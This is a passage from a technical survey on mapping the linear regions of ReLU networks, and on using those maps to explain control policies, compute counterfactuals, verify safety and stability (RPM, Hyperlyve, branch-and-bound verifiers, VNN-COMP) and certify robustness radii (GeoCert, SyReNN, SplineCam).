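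For a "why" explanation, their algorithm takes the inequalities of the cell that contains the observation, adds those under which the policy chooses the given action, and removes the redundant ones. The remaining inequalities are the explanation. In the example policy, the observation (−0.1, −0.1) lies in cell 001, where f is 1 and the policy always chooses action A. The explanation is x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0.

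This explanation is correct for every input that satisfies the two inequalities. But neither inequality is needed for the decision, because the policy also takes action A at x1 = 0.3. The inequalities describe where one law applies, and another law just outside leads to the same action. Woods and colleagues call the explanation minimally complete, which is true if it is meant to describe the linear region but not if it is meant to give the reason for the action. In a network with many small linear regions, the explanation may cover only a tiny part of the area where the policy takes the same action.

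For a "why not" explanation, the algorithm first checks whether the other action scores highest anywhere in the same cell. If it does, the explanation is the inequality between the two scores. For example, at (0.2, −1) the policy doesn't take action B because 1 − x1 is above 0.5. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries all patterns that differ in one entry, then all that differ in two, and so on, until it finds a cell where the other action can score highest. It then returns the inequalities that differ between the two cells.

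The policy can't choose action B anywhere in the cell containing (−0.1, −0.1). Flipping neuron 1 leads to cell 101, where the policy chooses B if x1 is above 0.5. The two cells differ in the sign of x1, but a useful explanation of why the policy doesn't choose B also has to include the condition x1 > 0.5. A user told only that x1 is not positive could raise it to 0.2 and find that the policy still chooses action A.

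The search may also miss the closest alternative. From (−0.1, −0.1), the nearest input in cell 101 where B ties with A is (0.5, −0.1), at a distance of 0.6. The point (0.25, 0.25) is only 0.49 away, but it lies in cell 111, which differs in two entries, so the search stops before reaching it. The search can also become very slow in larger networks. With 128 neurons, 128 patterns differ in one entry, 341,376 in three and 10.7 million in four, and most of them are empty. Moving from cell to cell across shared facets would avoid the empty ones.

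Woods and colleagues concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because the inequalities are numerous and complicated. For a policy with 12 inputs, an average cell can have 24 facets, each described by an inequality with 12 coefficients and a constant, so the explanation would contain 312 numbers. Woods and colleagues suggest training networks with many zero weights, which would make each inequality shorter.

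As an alternative, they propose listing the cell's corners. They argue that this list doesn't grow with the network, because a cell with D inputs has at most 2ᴰ corners, as a cube does. This is wrong because a cell with two inputs can be a hexagon, which has six corners rather than four, and six neurons in the first layer are enough to make one. For the cell with 12 inputs and 30 facets from the fourth section, the true maximum is about 41 times 2ᴰ. They also describe the corners as giving the lowest and highest value of each input, but those values describe the bounding box, and a list of them does stay the same size as the network grows.

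The paper contains no experiments or user study. Woods and colleagues say they need feedback from real users and regulators, for instance in shipping, to judge whether such explanations are good.

### The nearest input that changes the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For a loan application, it might be a slightly higher income. Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, compute it exactly from the region map:

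1. List all the cells of the network.
2. Cut each cell where the decision changes, so that every piece has one label.
3. For every piece with the desired label, find the point closest to the input. Return the closest of these points.

Finding the point of a polytope closest to a given input is a convex problem with a quadratic objective, so a solver can find the true minimum for each piece. The pieces cover every input with the desired label, so the closest of these points is the closest input with that label. For the example policy at (−0.1, −0.1), that input is (0.25, 0.25).

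Villani and colleagues tested the method on small classifiers with three layers of seven neurons, using four public datasets about personal income and credit. The times and average distances below are for two of these datasets. The three versions of PICE in the table below and Wachter's method found an answer for every input. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small changes that fool a classifier, succeeded for 88 per cent of the inputs from Adult and 82 per cent of those from Lending Club.

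| Method | Adult, seconds | Adult, distance | Lending Club, seconds | Lending Club, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE, all cells | 63.5 | 0.064 | 41.8 | 0.015 |
| PICE, only cells that contain data | 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| PICE, cells found by sampling nearby | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| Wachter | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.009 | 0.087 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.021 |

The exact method finds much closer answers than Wachter's, but takes around a minute. Searching only the cells that contain data is about 100 times faster and gave the same average distances here. This faster search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest answer, which could lie in a cell without data. Checking every cell that is closer than the best answer so far would restore the guarantee. In the example, once the search has found an answer at distance 0.6, only four of the seven cells are close enough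 to need checking.

*Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024) also restricts the search to cells that contain at least one data point. This breaks one large optimisation problem into smaller, easier ones. A separate constraint keeps the answers realistic, since the nearest input may combine values that never occur together.

The nearest answer can be impractical in other ways. It lies on the border between two decisions, so a small error can change the decision back. On the Adult dataset, only half of the points in a small box around it led to the new decision. Moving further in the same direction raised the share to 99 per cent. On the Lending Club dataset, the nearest answer changed 64 features on average, most of them presumably by tiny amounts. A variant that changed only three features was almost 150 times as far away, and it failed for 13 per cent of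 the inputs.

A policy that picks from a list of actions is a classifier, so the method also applies to it. For a physical system, which state is nearest depends on the units. If one input is in metres and another in radians per second, someone has to decide how many metres count as much as one radian per second. Some of the nearest states may also be physically impossible. Villani and colleagues measured distances and running times, which don't show whether the answers help anyone understand a decision.

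### Trees fitted to samples

A more common way to explain a policy is to run it, record its actions, and fit a small decision tree to the record. Logemann and Veith cite the algorithm VIPER (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) as an example. These trees usually test one input at a time, such as "is the speed above 3?", and a person can read them from top to bottom.

The exact tree is harder to read because its tests use weighted sums of all the inputs, but it matches the network everywhere. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this match for networks with one output. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) extends exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks, but its trees also need simplifying, using measures of how much each input matters, before they can serve as explanations.

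For the example policy, the exact tree has nine tests and ten leaves. A fitted tree could do almost as well with two tests, choosing action A if x1 and x2 are both below 0.5 and B otherwise. It would be wrong only in a triangle where both inputs are between 0 and 0.5 but add up to more than 0.5. This triangle makes up 0.8 per cent of the square, so a sample of 100 random inputs has a 46 per cent chance of including no points from it.

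Logemann and Veith object that a fitted tree covers only what the policy has done so far. A record of normal operation may contain no emergencies, so the tree's output for an emergency is a guess at what the network would do. If the network's behaviour is simple, like that of the voltage controller, a very small distilled policy, meaning a simpler model trained to imitate the original, can match it closely. Woods and colleagues make the stronger claim that a distilled policy necessarily performs much worse than the original, but they don't show this, and it isn't true in general.

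An engineer can also use the fitted tree to control the system and discard the network. The tree then doesn't have to match the network, and the triangle where they disagree is harmless as long as the tree's actions there are safe. But if the network stays in control, a proof about the fitted tree doesn't apply to the network's actions in that triangle.

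## Can a region map prove that a policy is safe?

A region map can prove that a policy is safe for a single decision. Suppose the safety requirement is "for every input in X, the output lies in Y", where X and Y are polytopes. The output is affine on each cell that intersects X, so one linear program (LP) per inequality of Y finds the worst case in the part of the cell inside X. If no worst case violates its inequality, the requirement holds for every input in X. Requirements about behaviour over time are harder to prove, because each action changes the next input.

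### One decision

Suppose the claim is that the example network f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)) never outputs more than 0.5 on the square [−2, 2]². This is one inequality to check on each of seven cells, so it takes seven LPs. The maximum output is 1 on the cells 001, 101, 011 and 111, and 0 on the other three, so the claim is false. The LPs also return counterexamples such as (0, 0).

The map also gives every counterexample. Together they cover 38 per cent of the square, the part where the two-action policy from the previous section chooses action A. An engineer can use them to find a smaller domain on which the claim is true. If x1 is restricted to between 0.5 and 2, only four cells are left, and the largest output on them is exactly 0.5.

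Some requirements don't need an LP once the cells are known. Xu and colleagues check whether an output always falls as one input rises. This requires only the sign of that input's gain in each cell. In the example, the gain of x1 is 0 or −1 in all seven cells and the network is continuous, so raising x1 never raises the output anywhere in the square. In Xu and colleagues' demonstration, a 20-neuron classifier violated such a requirement in one cell of the tested box.

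### From one decision to a whole run

A system can become unsafe even if every action stays within its limits. To study a whole run, we need the next state as a function of the current state. If the controller is a ReLU network and the system's dynamics are piecewise affine, this function is also piecewise affine, so it has a region map.

The one-state controller from the first section is a small example. The next state is x + u, where u is −x/2 limited to the range from −1 to 1, so the next state is

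- x + 1 for x ≤ −2
- x/2 for x between −2 and 2
- x − 1 for x ≥ 2.

The forward reachable set of a set of states contains every state the system can be in one step later. We compute it by applying each cell's law to the part of the set inside that cell. Starting from the interval [2, 4], the system is in [1, 3] after one step, in [0.5, 2] after two and in [0.25, 1] after three. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden set, the system is safe for those three steps.

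With more state variables, the image of a polytope under a law y = Cx + d is again a polytope. If C is invertible, substituting x = C⁻¹(y − d) into the cell's inequalities gives the inequalities for the image. Otherwise the program has to eliminate variables, which is slower.

The backward reachable set contains every state that leads into a given set. It is easier to compute because it needs no inverse. On each cell, we can turn a condition on the next state into one on the current state with the same substitution we used for forbidden outputs in the third section. In the example, the states that lead into [−2, 2] in one step are those in [−3, 3].

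An invariant set is one that the system never leaves once inside. Checking a single step is enough to prove that a set is invariant. The interval [−5, 5] maps into [−4, 4] in one step, so a system that starts between −5 and 5 stays there forever. The check takes six LPs, two for each cell.

A region of attraction is a set of states from which the system converges to a particular resting point. Vincent and Schwager compute such regions with RPM, their program for listing cells:

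1. In every cell, solve Cx + d = x. A unique solution inside the cell is a resting point.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of C. If all of them have magnitude below 1, the resting point is stable.
3. Find a polytope around the resting point that lies inside the cell and that the cell's law maps into itself.
4. Compute the backward reachable set of this polytope, then the backward reachable set of the result, and so on.

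In the example, only the middle cell has a resting point, 0, and C is 1/2 in that cell. The starting set can be [−2, 2], and each backward step extends it by 1 on both sides, so the system converges to 0 from every state.

### What RPM computed

For each of three systems, Vincent and Schwager trained a ReLU network to predict the next state and applied these methods to that network.

| System | Cells for one step | Result | Time |
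|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 248 | Regions of attraction for up to 30 steps | 1 minute for 10 steps |
| Pendulum with a motor | 217 | Control invariant set of 958 polytopes | 10 hours |
| Taxiing aircraft steered by camera | 93,298 | Two regions of attraction for 51 steps, 13,805 polytopes in all | 44 hours to list the cells |

The work grows quickly with the number of steps. Applying a network ten times is the same as applying one network made of ten copies, and for the oscillator this longer network has 33,946 cells. Vincent and Schwager needed to visit only 2,735 of them because the one-step function is a homeomorphism (a continuous, one-to-one function with a continuous inverse). For such a function, the states that lead into a connected set are themselves connected, so the program can start at the resting point and skip every cell that isn't next to one already found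 to contain states that lead into the set. This reduced the time from 16 minutes to one.

To check whether the function is a homeomorphism, they compute the determinants of the upper left 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and larger blocks of each cell's matrix C. If, for each block size, the determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all cells, the function is a homeomorphism. Several of their networks passed this test without being trained to.

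For the pendulum, the program computed a control invariant set, a set of states from which some sequence of motor actions keeps the pendulum inside the set forever. The program starts with the whole domain and repeatedly removes the states from which no action leads to a remaining state. The set stopped changing after 61 rounds. The motor's limit of 5 newton-metres is about half the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, and the domain excludes the hanging position. The resulting set has three separate pieces, one around the upright position and one on each side of the hanging position. It proves that a suitable controller exists, but a given policy may still let the pendulum leave the set.

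The aircraft model combines three networks: one that predicts the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, the controller, and one that predicts the next state. The controller is supposed to bring the aircraft to the centreline of the runway. The map has two stable resting points and an unstable one, so where the simulated aircraft settles depends on where it starts. A test that starts every run on one side might not reveal this dependence.

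### Stability proofs with an energy-like function

RPM's results hold for a learned model that moves in discrete steps. Yarbrough and colleagues instead prove stability for the original equations of motion, which can be smooth and nonlinear. Their program, Hyperlyve, uses a Lyapunov function, which is a function V of the system's state. V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

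Hyperlyve maps the network V, not the controller. The controller has no linear regions because its activation function in these experiments is tanh. It is part of the velocity f(x), the rate at which the state x changes.

With the resting point at the origin, the proof consists of three tests:

1. V(0) is 0.
2. V is positive at every corner of every cell, except at the origin. An affine function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner, so V is then positive everywhere else too.
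3. V decreases in every cell. On a cell, V has a constant gradient g, so it changes at the rate g · f(x), and this has to be negative.

For example, let V be |x1| + |x2| and let the velocity be (−x1, −x2). In the upper right quadrant g is (1, 1), so V changes at the rate −x1 − x2, which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

For a nonlinear f, the decrease test isn't an LP. Hyperlyve first searches for a counterexample, starting from the centre of the cell. If it finds none, it puts a box around the cell and computes an affine function that is at least as large as g · f(x) throughout the box. An LP then maximises this affine function over the part of the box inside the cell. If the maximum is negative, the cell passes. Otherwise the program halves the box and tries again on each half.

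A network trained on sample states rarely passes the check the first time. In one example with eight neurons and 16 cells, ten cells failed. Hyperlyve finds a counterexample in each failing cell, adds these counterexamples to the training data, and repeats the process until no cell fails.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared the whole process, including training, with three other methods. The times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

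| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 3,600 | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | error | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model, 3 nodes | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model, 10 nodes | 10 | over 3,600 | not run | not run | 77 |

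The methods train different kinds of functions and certify different sets of states, so these times don't isolate the effect of listing cells. A second experiment isolates it better by giving the same finished V to Hyperlyve and to two general-purpose verifiers that don't list cells, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. On the robot arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds, while both general-purpose verifiers ran out of time after an hour. On the epidemic models with seven to ten nodes, Hyperlyve took about three seconds and the other two again ran out of time. On the Lorenz system, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7. The general-purpose verifiers ran on a powerful graphics processor, and Hyperlyve ran on 64 processor cores.

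Hyperlyve can handle ten state variables because the certificate V is small. For the epidemic model with ten nodes, V has three layers of eight neurons and 107 cells. For the robot arm, V has three layers of 14 neurons, while the controller has four layers of 64. It can therefore be feasible to list a certificate's cells even when a policy the size of the controller would have too many to list.

### Gaps in the stability proof

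The certificate does not cover a small region around the resting point. V and its rate of change are both zero at that point, so rounding makes it impossible to prove a strict decrease arbitrarily close to it. Hyperlyve excludes the states in which every variable is below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value, so the tests prove convergence only to a tiny neighbourhood of the point. This hardly matters for most machines, and the competing methods exclude much larger regions, with radii from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1.

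A more serious problem is that a system can leave the domain. One of the test systems has the velocity (−x1 + x1x2, −x2) on the square [−10, 10]². At the state (10, 5) the velocity is (40, −5), so the system immediately leaves the square through its right side and enters a region where nobody has checked V. Yarbrough and colleagues say their certified domains are typically much larger than the regions of attraction that some competitors certify, but a certified domain isn't comparable to a region of attraction if runs can leave the domain.

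We can use the corners to find starting states whose runs never leave the domain. Let c be the smallest value of V on the domain's border, which occurs at one of the corners there. A run that starts inside the domain with V below c can't reach the border, because V would have to rise. The epidemic model doesn't need this step, because its equations keep its variables, which are infection levels, between 0 and 1.

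The last gap is motion along the sides between cells, where V has a kink. Yarbrough and colleagues' theorem only requires V to decrease inside cells. By continuity, V can't increase along the sides, but it could stay constant. They argue that a system that never settles would then have to follow a closed cycle along the sides. Such a cycle would have sharp corners, which a smooth velocity can't produce.

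This argument works for two state variables, where the sides are line segments. It fails for three or more, because the sides can then contain smooth curves. For a counterexample, let N be the largest of |x1|, |x2| and |x3|, and let V = N + ReLU(N − 1). The top face of the cube N ≤ 1, where x3 = 1, is a side between two cells, and V equals 1 on all of it. Suppose every state moves straight towards the origin, at a speed that drops smoothly to zero on the circle of radius 1/2 around the centre of this face, and states on or very close to the circle also rotate around the x3 axis. V decreases in the interior of every cell and the origin is the only resting point, but a state on the circle goes round it forever. With four variables, the path doesn't have to be a closed loop.

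The gap probably doesn't affect the published certificates. Hyperlyve accepts a cell only when the computed upper bound is strictly negative, and the LP constraints include the cell's sides, so an accepted network also decreases on the sides. In the counterexample, the bound could never become negative in the cells that touch the circle, so the program would keep halving boxes without accepting those cells.

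### How hard the question is

Deciding whether any input in X violates a requirement is NP-complete. Yarbrough and colleagues credit this result to the 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, and to later work by Sälzer and Lange. The problem is in NP because an activation pattern is a short proof that a violation exists, and this proof can be checked with one LP per inequality.

To see why it is hard, we can again turn a logical formula into a network. Every clause of the formula joins three true/false variables or their negations with "or". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 per variable, and let its output be the sum of two kinds of terms:

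- for every variable x, the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x and is zero only if x is 0 or 1
- for every clause, such as "a or b or not c", a term such as ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

No term is negative, so the output is zero exactly where all inputs are 0 or 1 and make every clause true. Proving that the output is always positive means proving that no assignment satisfies the formula, and no known method can do this in polynomial time. One hidden layer is enough for this network.

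As with counting cells, the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. If that number and the number of layers are fixed, a program can list and check all the cells in polynomial time. Yarbrough and colleagues say the same of their corner test, which is easy once the corners are known.

### Verifiers that don't list the cells

Most verifiers try to rule out many activation patterns at once. Huchette and colleagues call direct inspection of every piece prohibitive for this kind of question, because the number of pieces grows so quickly, and describe mixed-integer linear programming as an alternative. It adds to an LP some variables that may only be 0 or 1. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, its output y satisfies

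y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Uδ, y ≤ z − L(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

These inequalities force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. A single program with one such variable per neuron describes the network on the whole domain. The solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary LP, and then fixes individual δs to 0 or 1 only where it has to.

Reluplex instead adapts the simplex method. It lets variables temporarily violate the equations y = ReLU(z), repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases if repairs keep failing.

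*PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes another search of this kind. The verifier fixes some neurons as on or off and, for each of the others, requires only that the output y be at least 0 and at least the input z. If the resulting convex problem has no solution that violates the requirement, every pattern with those fixed neurons is safe, and the search backtracks. Otherwise it fixes another neuron, choosing one whose y is far from ReLU(z). In one set of 200 tests on digit classifiers with 784 inputs and 512 to 1,536 neurons, almost 130 needed fewer than 25 convex problems, even though such networks have too many cells to list over their whole input space.

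The best current verifiers replace most of these LPs with bounds that a graphics processor can compute quickly. The one-state controller shows how this works. It is

u = 1 − ReLU(x/2 + 1) + ReLU(x/2 − 1),

and the claim is that u never falls below −1 for x between −4 and 4. The sum z of the first neuron lies between −1 and 3, and on that range ReLU(z) is at most 3(z + 1)/4. For the second neuron, ReLU(z) is at least az for any slope a between 0 and 1. Putting both into the formula gives

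u ≥ −1/2 − a + (a/2 − 3/8)x.

With a = 0 or a = 1, this proves only that u is at least −2. The best choice, a = 3/4, raises that bound to −1.25, which still doesn't prove the claim.

The verifier then splits the first neuron into two cases, off and on. If it is off, the second is off too, and u is 1. If it is on, u = −x/2 + ReLU(x/2 − 1), which is at least −1 by the bound with a = 1. The verifier therefore proves the claim by checking two cases, although the network has three cells. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. In α,β-CROWN, α stands for the slopes, which the program improves by gradient ascent, and β stands for the part of the method that accounts for the splits when computing the bounds.

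Bounds can reduce the work much more in deep networks. In the folding example from the fifth section, each layer computes t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2). For x between 0 and 1, bounding the second neuron from below with slope a = 1/2 proves that t is at most 1, and a similar bound from above proves that t is at least 0. Repeating this for ten layers proves that the final output stays between 0 and 1, without enumerating the network's 1,024 cells. But such bounds usually become looser with every layer, and in the worst case branch and bound has to check exponentially many patterns.

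### When each approach works better

Vincent and Schwager compared RPM with older verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The requirement was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The face lattice method in the table computes exact reachable sets layer by layer, and Marabou is a verifier based on the simplex method. Times are in seconds on a single core.

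| Network | Requirement holds? | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | No | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 1,8 | No | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3,8 | Yes | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5,6 | Yes | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM is fastest when the requirement fails, because it can stop at the first violating cell. When the requirement holds, RPM has to visit every cell in the tested domain, and the face lattice method is about twice as fast. These networks have five inputs and 300 neurons, and the table doesn't include any of today's leading verifiers.

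The annual VNN-COMP competition provides more recent evidence. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first and Vibecheck second (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Both of these tools combine bounds with splitting. The benchmarks range from networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Most image questions concern a small neighbourhood of one picture, where many neurons never switch.

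Some tools in the competition still use exact methods. NNV, which came fifth, starts with random tests, then computes approximate reachable sets, and computes exact ones only if the approximations are too loose. α,β-CROWN can also use mixed-integer programming for small networks.

For a single yes-or-no question about a large network, branch and bound is usually the better choice. A region map is more useful for answering many questions about one small network, since the cells have to be listed only once. It is also useful for finding all the counterexamples, or the set of states that lead to a failure. It suits the Lyapunov tests because only the motion is nonlinear on a single cell, whereas a general verifier has to bound the kinks of V and the nonlinear motion at the same time. Hyperlyve therefore lists the cells of V and uses branch and bound inside each one.

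### What no proof covers

A proof shows only that a policy meets the stated requirement, which may not be enough to make the policy safe. The voltage controller from the previous section is almost constant, so it would easily meet a requirement that limits its setpoints, whether or not it keeps the voltage in the allowed range. The ACAS Xu requirement above covers only aircraft that approach from straight ahead. An engineer has to decide which requirements together amount to safety, and no verifier can check that decision.

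The model of the environment can also be wrong. Vincent and Schwager's aircraft results depend on a network that imitates the camera, and rain on the lens or an unfamiliar runway could make the real images very different from the network's. Their model also advances in steps of a fifth of a second, so the proof doesn't cover the motion between steps. Hyperlyve uses the exact equations, but these are still a model of the machine, with assumed masses, lengths and friction.

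A proof can cover limited modelling errors if the model includes a disturbance. Suppose the next state in the one-state example is x + u + w, where w is an unknown error. Without the error, the interval [−5, 5] maps into [−4, 4], so it remains invariant as long as w stays between −1 and 1. Convergence to 0 is less robust, because with an error of up to 0.1, the state is only guaranteed to approach the interval [−0.2, 0.2]. Vincent and Schwager describe a general method for computing invariant sets with disturbances, but someone still has to supply a bound on the error.

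Verifiers can have bugs. In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for the answer "safe". One participant, SobolBox, bases that answer on sampling and optimisation, and its author calls such results unsound. Vibecheck's developers wrote it largely with an AI coding assistant in two months. For a region map, a reader can use the LP multipliers from the third section to check each cell's result independently, but must also check that the cells cover the whole domain.

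Finally, the deployed network rounds its numbers, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. With rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a neuron whose sum is close to zero can be on in one and off in the other.

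Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues had to change the rules. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output satisfied them only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result against tools that had answered "safe". They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

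In practice, the solution to rounding error is to leave a margin. In the example, the largest output for x1 between 0.5 and 2 is exactly 0.5, so a limit of 0.5 leaves no room for rounding. A limit of 0.501 leaves a margin of 0.001, and for a small network an engineer can prove a bound on the rounding error and check that it is smaller than the margin. The proof covers only the weights that run on the device. If someone compresses the network to 8-bit numbers afterward, its cells and laws change, and the check has to be repeated on the new weights.

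## What can be done when a network is too large to map?

Most networks in use are too large to map fully, including the policy with 12 inputs and 128 neurons. An engineer can still map part of a network exactly, such as the cells around one input or those on one plane. The engineer can also rule out inputs that can't occur, or train the network to have fewer cells. Each option gives a narrower guarantee than a full map.

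### Growing a ball around one input

If a network picks a class or an action, one can ask how far an input can move before the decision changes. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, answer this exactly with an algorithm called GeoCert:

1. Compute the cell that contains the input x₀. If the decision changes inside the cell, keep only the part with x₀'s decision.
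2. Find the distance from x₀ to each side of this piece, and put the sides on a waiting list.
3. Take the nearest side off the list. If the decision changes there, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise, go to the cell across that side. If it is new, treat it like the first one and add its sides to the list. Return to step 3.

Computing each distance requires solving one linear program (LP) if distance is the largest change in any single input, or one quadratic program if it is straight-line distance.

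The two-action policy from the seventh section, which chooses action A where f(x) is above 0.5, is an example. Two sides of cell 001 are 0.1 away from the point (−0.1, −0.1). They lead to cells 101 and 011, where the decision changes at a distance of 0.6 from the point. Both cells also have a side that leads to 111, at a distance of 0.141. In 111 the decision changes at a distance of 0.495. This is now the smallest distance on the list, so the program stops after opening four of the seven cells.

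The answer is exact because a straight line from x₀ to the nearest change of decision crosses only sides that are closer than that change. The program therefore opens every cell along the line before it can stop at a more distant change. If it runs out of time, the smallest distance on the list is still a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest change.

Jordan and colleagues improve this bound with a limit on how fast the scores can change. In the example, action A leads by 0.5 at (−0.1, −0.1), and the lead shrinks by at most √2 per unit of distance. The decision therefore can't change within 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, of that point, and the program can prove this before it examines a second cell.

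GeoCert was tested on networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s in 784-pixel images. The table gives averages over 128 images. Fast-Lip is a program that relies only on limits to how fast the network's output can change, and MIP stands for mixed-integer programming.

| Hidden layers | Distance | Fast-Lip's lower bound | Exact radius | GeoCert, seconds | MIP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | Largest change | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
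| 10, 50, 10 | Straight-line | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 20, 20 | Largest change | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 20, 20 | Straight-line | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 | 5.8 |

GeoCert was slower than MIP in all four cases but did better under a time limit. On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had proved larger radii by then. In the five examples that Jordan and colleagues list, GeoCert's bounds were also 3 to 28 per cent larger than Fast-Lip's. The comparison with MIP is rough, though, because MIP tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could prove a radius of 2 but not one of 2.2.

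Verifiers have improved a lot since 2019. The programs from the previous section that combine bounds with splitting can test one radius at a time, and repeatedly halving the gap between a proven radius and a refuted one finds the largest safe radius to any precision. These programs also handle much larger networks than GeoCert, so they are usually the better choice if only the radius matters. GeoCert still has the advantage of returning the cells around the input with their affine functions.

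Growing a ball becomes harder as the number of inputs rises. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a cell has at least as many neighbours as the network has inputs or first-layer neurons, whichever is smaller. With 784 pixels and 1,000 first-layer neurons, every cell therefore has at least 784 neighbours. GeoCert can ignore sides farther away than a point already known to change the decision, but many sides may remain.

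### Lines and planes

A network restricted to a plane is a network with two inputs. Every point on the plane has the form p + sa + tb, where the point p and the directions a and b are fixed, so each first-layer sum is an affine function of s and t. The later layers stay the same. For the policy with 128 neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's informal estimate falls from 4 × 10¹⁶ cells to about 8,200.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, present a program that maps a line segment or a flat polygon. It stores each piece as a list of corners and works through the network layer by layer:

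1. Start with the whole segment or polygon as one piece.
2. Compute the next layer's sums at the corners of every piece.
3. If a neuron's sum is positive at one corner of a piece and negative at another, cut the piece where the sum is zero. Repeat this until no sum changes sign within a piece.
4. Apply ReLU and go on to the next layer.

In the example network, the program cuts the segment from (−2, 0.5) to (2, 0.5) into three pieces. Neuron 1 has sums of −2 and 2 at the two ends, so the program cuts the segment halfway, at (0, 0.5). Neuron 2 has a sum of 0.5 at both ends and makes no cut. Neuron 3 has sums of 0.5 at the left end, 0.5 at the new point and −1.5 at the right end, so the program makes a second cut at (0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the way from the new point to the right end. From left to right, the output on the three pieces is 0.5, 0.5 − x1 and 0.

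This proves that the output does not exceed 0.5 at any of the infinitely many inputs on the segment. But the output reaches 1 elsewhere in the square, and checking only the segment cannot detect that.

Sotoudeh and Thakur use the exact linear pieces of a network along a line to compute integrated gradients, which measure how much each input contributed to an output. An input's contribution is the average gradient with respect to that input along a line from a reference input to the actual input, multiplied by the change in that input. The usual method estimates the average from sample points, but once the pieces are known, it can be computed as a finite sum. On the segment above, the slope in x1 is 0 except on a stretch of length 0.5, where it is −1, so the contribution of x1 is exactly −0.5.

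*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) maps the cells on a plane through the input space of much larger networks. The program draws all of a layer's lines within a cell at once. The crossing points and the segments between them form a graph, and the smallest closed loops in this graph are the new cells. To find a loop, the program picks a segment and searches for the shortest other path between its ends. It then draws the next layer's lines inside each new cell. Everything except the search for loops is matrix arithmetic, which runs fast on a graphics processor.

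For a network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 neurons, the program found 132,000 cells in 134 seconds. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 cells for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues replaced max-pooling layers with average pooling for simplicity, so the map is exact only for the altered network.

*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still describes SplineCam as typically used on planes and leaves higher-dimensional slices to future research. Restricting a network to a five-dimensional slice gives a network with five inputs, which newer programs such as Hyperlyve could in principle map if the network is small enough.

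Humayun and colleagues found that statistics such as the average size of a cell varied little between randomly oriented planes through the same image. They suggest that one plane may be enough to characterise the cells in that part of the input space. One plane may be enough for averages, but it doesn't help find a rare failure, because almost all inputs lie off the plane. A slice is most useful when the question concerns only that slice, such as what a policy does when speed and height vary and the other ten sensors stay at their normal values.

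### Ruling out inputs that can't occur

Shrinking the domain box reduces the number of cells, but the domain can be any polytope. Jordan and colleagues prove that if we intersect all the cells with a polytope, the resulting pieces still fit together side to side, so algorithms that walk across facets still work.

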